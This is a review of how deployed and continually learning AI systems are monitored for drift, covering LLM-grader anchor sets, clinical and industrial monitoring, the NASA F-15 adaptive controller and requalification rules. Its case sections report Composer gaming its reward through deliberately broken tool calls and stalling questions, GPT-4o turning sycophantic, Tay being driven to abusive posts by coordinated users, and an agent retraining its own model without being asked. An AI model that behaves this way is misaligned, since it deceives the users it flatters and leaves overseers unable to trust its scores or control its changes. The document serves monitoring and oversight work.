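When a team uses a language model to grade another model's answers, the grader's provider may update it without notice, and scores may then fall even though the answers are as good as before. Factories check their gauges against reference parts for a similar reason, since a worn gauge can make good products look bad. Zhou and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee also fails if the language model that answers the yes/no questions changes during monitoring.

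*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a way to tell whether a product has got worse or its grader has changed. The method needs an anchor set of finished answers that people have already graded. After every few live answers, the current grader scores one of these again. Because the anchor answers stay the same, only a change in the grader can alter their scores, whereas rerunning a system on fixed questions detects changes in the system.

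For each anchor answer, the monitor calculates g = (grader's score − human score + 1)/2, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares it with g₀, the average at the start. Each of the five grading criteria has two stakes. One grows when g falls below g₀, which means the grader has become harsher, and the other grows when g rises above g₀. The monitor signals if any of the ten stakes reaches 100, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 10 per cent.

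Li compared this with the common practice of repeating a significance test at the 5 per cent level whenever a new score arrives. Each repeat adds false alarms, as each extra chart does. Li's streams contained 1,200 items, one in five of which was an anchor answer, so each stream allowed up to 240 tests. Successive tests share most of their data, so they are far from independent, but 75 per cent of the unchanging streams still produced a false alarm, the same rate that 27 independent tests would give.

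The table gives the results for general assistant answers. After item 300, Li either replaced the grader with a slightly more lenient model or told the original grader to be stricter. Li set the threshold for Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, using extra unchanging streams. The delays are medians over the streams in which the method detected the change.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Lenient grader detected | Strict grader detected | Delay, lenient / strict |
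|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on the anchor set | 3% | 97% | 97% | 498 / 370 items |
| Repeated 5% test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 130 / 138 items |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 555 / 530 items |

The repeated test looks fast only because it signals so readily. In 16 of 60 streams, it signalled before the change happened. On a second data set of text summaries, the betting method detected 83 per cent of the lenient graders and all of the strict ones.

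Detection depends heavily on the size of the anchor set and on how often the grader rescores answers from it. The main experiments used 200 answers and rescored one every five items. With 50 answers and one rescoring every 20 items, only 7 per cent of the lenient graders were detected. At 400 items a week, even the main setup would take almost nine days to detect the lenient grader. All the changes came at item 300, so the experiments do not show how the delay would grow if the grader first stayed the same for months.

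To decide what has changed, Li's rule combines the anchor monitor with an ordinary monitor of live scores. If the live scores trigger an alarm, the rule waits for a set number of items. It blames the grader if the anchor monitor also signals by then, and otherwise the system. The strict grader is the real test of this rule, because the live monitor looks only for falling scores and a lenient grader cannot set it off. With a wait of 50 items, the rule wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 runs. A wait of 300 items reduced this to 10. For the summaries, where the strict instruction lowered scores more, the errors fell from 5 to none. (The abstract reports 240 correct verdicts out of 240 for the summaries, but the results cover 120 runs.)

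In half of the 120 runs, the system had also become worse. The rule has no verdict for both changes at once, so blaming the grader counted as correct in these runs. Li reasons that nobody can trust the live scores until the team has dealt with the grader. That is sensible, but a team that takes "the grader changed" to mean "the product is fine" would overlook a real decline. The human grades can also go out of date, as with any anchor set.

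### Charting the pushes on a model's parameters

When the correct answers arrive, a team can monitor each case's score vector as well as the error rate. The score vector lists how training on that case would push each of the model's parameters. In a model that fits its training data as well as it can, the score vectors for that data average to zero. If the relation between inputs and answers later changes, the vectors for new cases tend to point the same way. They can reveal a change that makes some predictions better and others worse while the total number of errors stays the same.

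In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2026) studied how to set the control limit for a chart that plots a multivariate EWMA of the score vectors. Zhang, Bui and Apley introduced this method in 2023. Their version fits the model to half the data and sets the limit from the other half. To keep false alarms to 0.1 per cent of points, the second half generally needs at least 10,000 cases, because the limit depends on the most extreme one in a thousand.

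Wu and Apley instead use all the data for both purposes. They bootstrap the training data 100 times, refit the model to each new sample, treat the roughly 37 per cent of cases that the sample left out as future data, and set the limit from the results. The left-out groups are small, so their averages vary more than those of a real future stream would, which the method has to correct for. With 2,000 training cases and their EWMA setting of λ = 0.01, the uncorrected variance would eventually be about 25 per cent too large, so the limit would be too high and the chart would be too slow to signal drift.

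In the first example, a model had learned the line y = 16x + 5 from 2,000 cases. After 200 new cases, half of the data began to follow y = 12x + 3. In a typical run, the chart signalled at the 58th case after the change. Without a change, false alarms stayed near the target of 0.1 per cent of points, while the older method exceeded 6 per cent. In the second example, a neural network predicted the energy of two masses on springs. The false alarm rate again stayed on target with the new limits, while the older method's rate was up to nearly 100 times too high.

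The chart needs the correct answer for every case, and it doesn't work for models based on decision trees. For neural networks, Wu and Apley monitor only the last layer, which had 33 of the few thousand parameters in their example. The method would also be hard to use on a model that keeps training, because training follows these same pushes until they cancel out. Retraining on the new cases would bring the average back towards zero and erase the signal, much as the polymer plant's catalyst adjustments hid a change in its raw material. Each new version would need its own limit, which would take another 100 refits.

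### Detectable changes and harmful ones

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built a change that a monitor could detect but could do no harm. They used two fixed neural networks that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Each turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, from which its last layer calculates the outputs. Many combinations of changes to these numbers cancel out in that calculation. The researchers applied one such combination, which left all the outputs the same to 13 decimal places.

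A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. Both results were accurate, but a hospital that treated the first monitor's alarms as evidence of worse diagnoses would have been wrong every time.

The researchers then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The monitor of internal numbers signalled in 97 per cent of these tests and the output monitor in 52 per cent, while each signalled in 3 to 7 per cent of tests on unaltered images. The researchers measured harm as the worsening of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Predicting this harm from the average change in output probabilities gave a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 from assuming the average harm of the other kinds of alteration. The monitor of internal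 numbers predicted harm no better than that assumption did.

Output monitoring is not always the better choice. When the researchers defined harm as a loss in the ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones, the internal numbers predicted it best, and the change in output probabilities predicted it less accurately than assuming the average loss would have. In 22 of the 60 tests, the networks' stated probabilities even became more accurate by one common measure. A team therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a monitor, and it needs some correct answers to check that the monitor tracks that harm.

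Neither network met the researchers' own quality requirement, so the exact figures are less reliable. The main finding also held in two other networks that did meet it. Monitors of the internal numbers signalled at all six harmless changes, while monitors of the outputs signalled at none of them. "Harm" here means a worse score on a test set, and no patients were involved.

Another approach is to test for harm directly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting test to detect when a model's risk exceeds a set limit, whatever caused the change. Like a cap on failures, this test lets a learning system change, but it requires measuring the risk, which usually means waiting until the correct answers are known.

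### None of the monitored models kept learning

The methods cannot be ranked by their detection delays in these experiments because the planted changes differed in kind and size. The table lists what each method requires and the results it produced.

| Study | What the monitor watched | Labels needed during use | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Reviews, photographs, doctors' edits | None, but 30 cases from before the change | Rarer than the target in nearly every test | Shorter than for fixed monitors |
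| Zamzmi and colleagues | Similarity of images to the training images | None | Some before the children's X-rays arrived | Up to two days with CUSUM |
| Li | A grader's scores on anchor answers | 200 answers graded once by people | 3% of streams | 205 to 555 items |
| Wu and Apley | Score vectors | The correct answer for every case | About 0.1% of points | 58 cases in one example |
| Badea and colleagues | Internal numbers and outputs | None, except to measure harm | 3 to 7% of tests | Not measured; each test used 200 images |

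In all five studies, the monitored model stayed fixed or changed once. Zhou and colleagues' monitor learned continually, but the scribe it tracked was updated only once. Helm and colleagues charted agents that kept updating their memories, but they did not introduce a harmful change to test whether the chart would reveal it.

It is therefore unknown how well these monitors work without a stable period to learn from. On the reviews, Zhou and colleagues' monitor needed 30 calibration cases and another 30 before it started betting. If the audited model changed as often as Composer, those 60 cases would come from about five versions in the weekly audit, so the monitor's baseline would already include several changes.

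No one has shown that these monitors can pick out one harmful update among many harmless ones. An e-detector that looks for any change should eventually raise an alarm when the system learns successfully, as it did when the scribe improved. An anchor set could fail to reveal a grader's errors, because the system's answers may become unlike the anchor answers as the system learns. The grader could then misjudge the new style while scoring the anchor answers exactly as before.

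Changes in the system and changes in the grader are also harder to separate if the system trains on the grader's scores. In Li's experiments, a stricter grader changed the scores but could not affect the answers. If the system learned from those scores, its answers would soon change too. Li's rule would correctly identify the grader as the cause, but restoring the old grader would not undo what the system had learned from the new one.

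Researchers could test much of this by training a model on good data for several weeks and then adding a small amount of harmful data to one update. They would know which update was bad, so they could measure how long it took to detect and count the false alarms on the other updates.

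## What monitoring of deployed systems has shown

Nobody knows in advance when a deployed system will change, so a monitoring chart that shows no alarms may mean that nothing went wrong or that the chart failed to detect a change. The best-documented case is a locked model in a hospital. There is less evidence about models that companies update occasionally, and most of what is known about models that learn during use comes from their developers.

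### A locked model charted for a year

Emergency doctors often order blood cultures, which look for bacteria in the blood, for patients who turn out not to need them. Researchers in Amsterdam built a model that uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the chance that a culture will be positive. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) ran the model in the background of the hospital's record system from October 2021 to September 2022. Doctors could not see its predictions, which covered 3,035 visits. Every month, the researchers charted the model's AUC, its Brier score and a third measure that focuses on the rarer positive cases. They also charted facts about the patients, such as how many were admitted to hospital.

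The AUC averaged 0.78, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range of earlier tests, and none of the three performance scores crossed its control limits. The share of patients admitted fell over the year and did cross its limits. Schinkel and colleagues think it fell mainly because Covid rules and treatment protocols were gradually relaxed, and that patients may have been less ill. The model also handled 328 Covid cases adequately, although its training data contained none.

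An alarm about admissions, like one about inputs, can show that the patients have changed without showing that the predictions have got worse. If the hospital had retrained its model whenever such a chart signalled, it would have replaced a model that apparently still worked. Schinkel and colleagues use these charts to choose a repair once performance has fallen. If the share of positive cultures has changed, the hospital can adjust the constant that sets the model's average prediction. If the mix of patients has changed, it can recalibrate the model. But a population change can also make predictions worse, as in a study they cite by Parikh and colleagues, where shifts during the pandemic substantially worsened a model that predicted deaths. An alarm about the patients is therefore a good reason to check the outcomes early, but not to retrain the model.

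The lack of alarms on the performance charts is weaker evidence of stable performance than it appears. The hospital had about 250 visits a month, of which about 34 had positive cultures. With so few positives, a standard formula gives the monthly AUC a standard error of about 0.05, so three-sigma limits would run from about 0.63 to 0.93. The observed monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. (The reported standard deviation of 0.02 is too small for values that far apart, and may be the standard error of their mean.) If the true AUC had fallen to 0.70, the chart would have had about a one in ten chance of raising an alarm each month, and the first alarm would have taken nine months on average. The year's combined results are stronger evidence, because they put the AUC within about 0.03 of 0.78.

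The researchers also calculated the chart's limits from the same twelve months they were judging. In the training data, 6.3 per cent of cultures were contaminated. The average during the study was 10.3 per cent, but the chart never signalled because its baseline already included the higher rate. Assuming one culture per visit, limits based on the training data would have triggered an alarm for any month above about 10.9 per cent, and the worst month reached 14.6 per cent.

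Hiding the predictions made the evidence cleaner, because no doctor could act on them and change the outcome. But the tool is meant to persuade doctors to skip cultures for low-risk patients. Once they do, those patients will have no culture results to compare with the predictions, and the hospital won't be able to tell whether the model is missing infections. The study therefore doesn't show how well the same charts would work after launch.

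### How hospitals and companies monitor in practice

Few hospitals monitor their AI as thoroughly as the one in Amsterdam. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Most of the radiologists' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. The most common form of monitoring was manually comparing the AI's results on past cases with the radiologists' written reports. Automated and statistical methods were much rarer. The radiologists lacked time and staff for monitoring, and their colleagues did not reliably record the AI's errors because doing so added to their workload. Some vendors could not explain how to monitor their own products.

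The written report is an imperfect standard because, if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing it, both may contain the same mistake. The sample probably also makes practice look better than it is, since Chow and colleagues approached radiologists with experience or interest in AI, and 20 of the 36 they invited declined or did not reply. They cite a 2022 survey by Becker and colleagues in which 58.4 per cent of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. International radiology societies prefer continuous monitoring but accept a yearly evaluation as a minimum. With a yearly check, a fault that starts at a random time would continue for six months on average before anyone looked for it.

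Companies outside medicine collect more data but struggle to interpret it. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Teams in six sessions tracked summaries of the model's predictions, such as the share of positive ones. Teams in five tracked summaries of the inputs, and teams in only four tracked outcomes such as sales. Four of the seven sessions were with teams at an early stage, which the researchers define as mostly manual work with basic tracking that teams rarely act on.

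An alert about changed data may come from a failed processing job, a sales campaign or the time of year, and its size does not show whether anyone needs to act. Staff have to compare error messages from several systems and ask other teams what happened. Outcomes may not show whether action is needed either. One practitioner said it was hard to link a change in a model to business results observed "all the way at the end". In three sessions, teams said their own interventions hid the outcomes they needed to see. For example, a shop that recommends one product never learns how the customer would have responded to another.

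Investigators also need to know what changed, which is harder if nobody asked for the change. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which an agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

There is little evidence about which monitoring methods work in deployed systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live use. Evidence was especially scarce for generative AI, and most of it came from vendors and other sources outside academic journals. Existing methods largely automate detection. People still do much of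 the work of setting up monitors, finding causes and deciding how to respond, so faster detection helps little if nobody investigates the alarm promptly.

### Periodic updates on a production line

Feuerriegel's study of 25 product configurations at Bosch is some of the best evidence that forgetting matters outside the laboratory, because mistakes on the old configurations still cost money. But the study's saving of more than 40 per cent comes from comparing ways of updating a model, and does not show how quickly factory staff would notice forgetting.

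A chart of average accuracy could easily miss a drop on one configuration. If the 25 configurations are equally common and an update lowers accuracy on one of them from 95 to 70 per cent, the overall average falls by only one percentage point. The factory can catch such drops by keeping a separate test set for each configuration and rerunning all of them after each update, but the work grows with every new product. The first version needs one test and the last needs 25, which adds up to 325 tests instead of the 25 needed to check each new product once.

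Results from one factory may also not transfer to another. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for camera-based inspection of industrial products, trained detectors on sequences of tasks in different orders. Performance depended on both the task order and the type of detector. A method that preserved old skills through Bosch's 25 configurations might therefore do worse in a factory that introduces its products in a different order.

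### Products that learn from their users

Cursor's two models are the clearest public examples of products whose weights change several times a day. Cursor's developers have published what they changed and some of what went wrong, but not a continuous record of the models' performance.

The results for Tab, the model that suggests edits, look very different depending on the measure. Jackson and colleagues report that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The developers wanted fewer unwelcome suggestions, so the acceptance rate was closest to their aim. A team that did not know this and tracked only the number of suggestions could have mistaken the fall for a breakdown.

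Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks, found ways to score well without doing the work. It learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and to send broken tool calls (invalid requests to read a file or run a command) when it was likely to fail at a task. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so a broken call could not lower Composer's score. They fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

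The training data would not have shown this fault, because the system discarded the cases that revealed it. A chart of the share of discarded examples could have caught it without needing correct answers. Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring caught the fall in editing, but not how they discovered the broken calls, how many versions had either fault, or how long each fault lasted, so readers cannot calculate a detection delay. They also do not report how often the tests before release stopped a version.

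They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because users who want to get something done will complain. This is plausible for broken code, which a programmer will soon notice, but less convincing for faults that users do not mind or cannot see, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works. User reactions also affect both the rewards and some of the measures in the live comparisons, such as how often people send a dissatisfied message. If those reactions favour something harmful, training will reinforce it and it will score well on those measures.

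Delayed feedback may also become a problem. Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within about an hour, well inside its five-hour cycle, but the developers expect future agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Users could then react to one version's work after another version had replaced it, so a team would have to record which version did each task before it could chart anything useful.

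Some unwanted behaviors appear before release. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes monitoring the model during training and adding rewards when odd behavior emerged. At one point the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. A team might not have thought to test for either behavior beforehand, but both are easy to count once someone has noticed them, so the team can chart them in later versions.

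### A neural network that learned in flight

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that kept learning during flight. The networks were meant to help the pilot control a damaged aircraft by adjusting the flight controls until it responded normally again. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) lists gaining experience in verifying such software among the project's aims. Verification was difficult because the controller changed during the flight. Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010), in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, explain that these changes tend to be so nonlinear that they are difficult or impossible to analyse with standard techniques.

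NASA therefore limited what the networks could do as well as testing them. According to Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the engineers capped the size of the networks' weights and put a safety monitor called a floating limiter between the networks and the controls. The limiter had a fixed outer range and, inside it, a narrower window that followed the networks' commands. Commands could change at full speed within the window, but those that moved quickly in one direction reached its edge, where the limiter slowed them down. If commands stayed at the edge too long or went outside the outer range, the experimental system switched off and the aircraft returned to its ordinary controls.

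This design combines a moving baseline with a cap on the total distance. The window let the controls make the large, slow corrections that a damaged aircraft needs, and the outer range limited how far they could go. In normal flying the limiter gave no false alarms, though it switched the system off a few times when pilots flew aggressively. A company could similarly limit a learning model by allowing only small changes each day and capping the total change since the last qualified version. But the aircraft had a simpler controller ready to take over at once, which most AI products lack.

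The engineers increased the risk gradually, flying the new controller first without learning, then with learning but no damage, and then with simulated failures of increasing severity. For each failure, pilots rated the handling with the learning switched off and on. In one set of tests, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, and the pilots had to hold a precise position beside another aircraft. The table gives their ratings for fine control and for the tendency to oscillate. Lower ratings are better, and where a pilot rated pitch and roll separately, the worse rating is shown.

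| Position of frozen surface | Pilot | Fine control, learning off → on | Oscillation, learning off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4, later 3 |
| Normal | B | 4 → 7 | 4 → 4 |
| 2° away | A | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
| 2° away | B | 3 → 7 | 2 → 5 |
| 4° away | A | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| 4° away | B | 3 → 4 | 2 → 2 |

With the surface frozen 2° from its normal position, learning helped pilot A but made the aircraft much worse for pilot B. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the difference to the weights that the networks had learned on each flight (*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). They fixed the final weights in a mathematical model of the aircraft, then varied them one at a time. One weight, which let rolling motion influence the pitch controls, had caused most of pilot B's trouble. A larger value of another weight would have corrected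 it.

A safeguard kept the networks from learning that larger value. The engineers had set the networks to ignore errors below a certain size, chosen using simulated flights, so that they would not react to every small error. Pilot B's roll errors stayed below that size even while the aircraft oscillated. The limiter was not designed to catch this kind of fault either, because it checked the size and speed of the networks' commands, not how well the aircraft handled. The problem showed up in the pilots' ratings, and the recorded weights made it possible to find the cause. A company that saves each version of its model, rather than only the latest, can investigate in the same way.

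The pilots were learning too. With the networks switched off both times, Pilot A first rated fine control with the frozen surface 5, then rated it 3 on a later flight. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not practised on milder failures. Users of an AI product also adapt to its faults, for example by rewording their questions, so their success rate may improve even if the model has not.

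Only two pilots gave these ratings, at a single altitude and speed. Learning did not worsen handling in undamaged flight. But the engineers had to tune the system extensively to make it work across its whole range, and Bomben and colleagues admit that this contradicts the promise that it could deal with unforeseen failures.

Other researchers developed monitors to run alongside the F-15's networks. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* describes one that detects unfamiliar patterns and uses their strength and duration to tell brief disturbances from real failures. A second monitor checks whether the learning is settling, and a third measures confidence in each output. Because a network may settle on weights that make the aircraft handle badly, the result still needs to be checked even when the learning is stable.

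### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI updated the model periodically, so this was not a case of continuous learning, but the training had begun to use user reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from being too agreeable.

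The update had generally done well on test sets, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for excessive agreement. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the quantitative results were good.

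The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

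Tracking user ratings would probably not have helped. Users tend to reward agreement, so the ratings might have risen, and a team would have taken the rise as good news. The same kind of rating was used in both the training and the trial before release, so the trial was a poor check on the training's effects.

A control chart that tracked agreement directly could have detected the change. Suppose OpenAI had kept an anchor set of 400 conversations in which a user proposes something plainly unwise, and the old version endorsed 5 per cent of the proposals. The upper control limit would be 8.3 per cent. If the new version endorsed 10 per cent, a single run before release would have had about an 86 per cent chance of exceeding that limit. These figures are invented, since OpenAI has not published the size of the change, but they suggest that the statistical method was adequate. OpenAI had not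 measured this behaviour before release. It has since said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a release.

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before merging them into one model. Bio-creep involves a series of small losses, but here each adjustment seemed to be an improvement, and the damage appeared only when they were combined. A record of approved adjustments would not have revealed it. Finding it required testing the merged model and measuring the property that got worse.

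### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft expected it to improve as it interacted with more people. Exposure to the public was enough to make its behaviour go wrong, without the release of a new version.

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says the company built filters, ran user studies with varied groups and stress-tested its chatbot Tay before release. Microsoft had also run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which 40 million people in China were using. Within Tay's first 24 hours on Twitter, a group of users launched a coordinated attack, and Tay posted racist and abusive messages. Microsoft says it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. The post does not mention staff ignoring an internal alarm, so the gap seems to have been in the tests and not in the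 response to a warning.

Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day, according to Stuff's *Microsoft: Sorry about our racist, abusive Twitter bot*. The company did not restore an earlier version, which might have had the same weakness.

It is unclear how much of Tay's behavior came from learning. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) describes a vulnerability that made Tay repeat what users said to it, which could also happen in a locked program. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and eventually generated offensive posts of its own, which fits learning better but does not prove it. Microsoft's account doesn't explain the mechanism. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can cause failures that tests with friendly users miss, but weak evidence about how fast a learning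 system can drift.

A daily chart would have been too slow, because the whole incident fell between two points. A count of abusive posts every few minutes could have caught it if the counting software detected the abuse. Microsoft's existing filters did not stop these posts, so a chart that relied on the same filters might have stayed flat while the abuse continued. A separate measure, such as complaints from other users or a person reading a random sample of posts, would have had a better chance. But one clearly abusive public post is reason enough to stop the system without waiting for the count to cross a control limit.

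## When drift should force requalification

Switching Tay off protected the public, but Microsoft would have needed new evidence before it could safely launch a similar chatbot. Similarly, whenever a process changes or goes wrong, drug manufacturers have to decide whether the old evidence still holds and, if not, how much of the acceptance testing to repeat.

### Reviews by date and reviews by event

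The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), the part of the EU's GMP guidelines on qualification and validation, covers both scheduled checks and changes. Manufacturers should evaluate their equipment "at an appropriate frequency" to confirm it remains in a state of control. If they repeat tests on a fixed schedule, they must justify the interval, define the criteria and consider whether small changes have built up. The annex gives no detailed method, so LOGFILE (2023) advises each company to write its own.

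A periodic review can consist mostly of reading records. PIC/S's *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026) suggests looking at equipment changes, maintenance and deviations. Reviewers may then decide that new tests are necessary, because "a series of minor changes may represent a major change over time".

A planned change needs its own assessment, regardless of when the next review is due. Under Annex 15, staff evaluate how the change might affect quality and the validation, plan any requalification, and review the supporting data before final approval. Where appropriate, they also check afterwards that the change worked.

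For manufacturing processes, unlike equipment, fixed schedules now play little part in deciding when to revalidate. *New EU GMP Annex 15 Revision published* notes that the 2015 text dropped regular revalidation, and PIC/S explains that ongoing verification has replaced it. Monitoring should catch unintended gradual changes, while intentional ones go through an assessment. The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Process Validation Guidance* (2004), non-binding advice for medical device makers, recommends considering periodic revalidation for processes such as sterilisation, where small changes may go undetected or seem unimportant at the time.

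Annex 15 is under revision. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) schedules a draft for December 2026 and publication for April 2028. The revision's main purpose is to make the annex mandatory for manufacturers of active substances, so it is unlikely to settle anything about learning systems.

### From a chart signal to an investigation

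A control chart signal alone does not end a validated state. The Global Harmonization Task Force treats a point outside the limits as a sign that the process has changed and a reason to look for the cause. If the trend is harmful, the manufacturer investigates, may then take corrective action, and considers revalidation.

Pazhayattil reports in *Continued Process Verification* that regulators had given manufacturers no guidance on reacting to such signals, so a working group of the Parenteral Drug Association, an industry body, drew up a decision tree. The group calls a point that is outside the control limits but is not a specification failure a "yellow flag". The tree has a separate path for points caused by an isolated outside event. If the point reflects common-cause variation, staff may be justified in revising the limits. If it has a special cause, they look for the root cause and fix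 it.

Revising the limits is the riskiest of these options for a learning system. A team that cannot explain a slow decline could call it ordinary variation and widen the limits, which would hide the decline as effectively as a moving baseline does.

Suppose the weekly audit of 400 answers finds 18 failures, or 4.5 per cent. At the baseline rate of 2 per cent, a result this bad would occur about once in 710 weeks, so something has probably changed. The result is below the specification limit of 5 per cent, but the true failure rate could be above it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 7 per cent, and a model with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would have 18 or fewer failures in 38 per cent of audits.

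The company should pause learning at once, which has few downsides and keeps the model from changing while it is studied. It should then check the measurement. People can regrade the 18 failures and a random sample of the answers that passed, without seeing the earlier grades. They should also check whether the failures come from a few users or a single day.

The team then reruns the anchor set on the current version and the last qualified one. If the current version does worse, the model has changed. If both do equally well, the inputs or the correct answers may have changed, or the anchor set may not cover the fault.

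If most of the extra failures occurred while the order database was down for an afternoon, the company can record the cause, keep that afternoon's data out of training and let the model resume learning. If the failures began with Tuesday's update, the company should remove the update and test whether that fixed the problem. If nobody can find a cause, the old evidence may no longer apply, so the company should requalify the model on fresh cases.

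During this work, the company may need temporary safeguards, such as having staff approve every refund. FDA expects something similar of drug makers. *What does "State of Control" mean for the FDA?* describes a warning letter in which the agency required "interim controls" until the manufacturer had fully carried out its corrective measures.

### Four positions on learning systems

The strictest position is that a team should retest the system after every change. The best argument for this is that the evidence always describes the version in use. Bhandari (2026), in *CSV Assumes The AI System Sits Still*, recalls opening a validation file with every signature in order and finding that the model had been retrained twice since approval without change control. Bhandari wants each retraining to have a defined trigger, a check on data quality, a comparison with the original acceptance criteria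 and a documented approval.

The amount of grading depends on how often the model changes. At 400 graded answers per version, a model that updates as often as Composer, with 33 versions a week, would need more than 13,000 graded answers a week. Even a good test rejects some good versions, and at that rate it would do so regularly.

Another position is that a system needs requalification only when it leaves an approved range. Design spaces work this way, and predetermined change control plans and the EU AI Act use versions of the same idea. If the original tests covered the whole range, their evidence still applies when the system moves within it. Drug inspectors already accept this approach for some self-adjusting factories. PIC/S describes processes under continuous verification as "typically adaptive (learning) systems", and expects manufacturers to validate the mathematical models that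 control them.

However, PIC/S also considers it essential to understand how materials and settings affect the product. Nobody understands language models that well, so a model's approved range can cover only the behaviour that the team measures. The drawback is that unmeasured behaviour can change without triggering a test.

Others would set the response by the level of risk. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. The group grades drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system may justify suspending it, while slow, small drift in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. The strongest argument for this approach is that it directs effort to where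 patients could be harmed.

A weakness of using thresholds to trigger requalification is that people have to agree on the levels. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting warning and action thresholds in advance but leave the numbers to each application. *When AI Meets GxP*, an opinion piece by Kalidoss on ISPE's blog, offers a simpler scheme in which staff log minor drift, run targeted tests for moderate drift, and revalidate the affected parts or pause the system for major drift. But it lists model retraining under major drift, so a system that retrains every night would be in the highest class every day.

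The last position is to requalify the system on a fixed schedule. This doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first, so it can catch faults that the monitoring was not designed to measure. But when something goes wrong, requalification has to wait for the next scheduled date. With quarterly tests, the average delay would be more than six weeks. The work is also wasted when nothing has gone wrong.

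For most learning systems, combining these approaches makes more sense than relying on any one of them. An approved range can cover routine updates, as long as specific events force a closer review. The level of risk can determine the size of the resulting test, and testing on a fixed date can catch faults that triggered no alarm.

### What each event calls for

A company can respond to an event by investigating while the system runs, pausing learning, rolling back to an earlier version, or requalifying in part or in full. The right choice depends on how far the event undermines the existing evidence.

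| Event | Immediate response | Requalification |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed breach of a specification limit | Roll back, or hand the work to people if the old version fails too | Full, for the replacement version |
| Confirmed control signal without a breach | Pause learning and investigate | In part if the model is the cause; in full if no cause is found |
| Too far from the last qualified version | Pause learning | Full |
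| Inputs or uses outside the tested range | Keep the system within that range | In part, for the new inputs or uses |
| Changed learning procedure or data source | Pause learning and roll back any affected version | In part for a new source; in full for a new training goal |
| Failed grader or lost labels | Pause learning and repair the measurement | The grader, and any version trained on its bad grades |
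| A single severe failure | Switch off the affected function or roll back | In part, with a large test for that failure |

A confirmed breach means the system is unfit for use, whatever the cause, so the company should protect users before it finishes investigating. A control signal without a breach is less urgent because the system may still meet its requirement.

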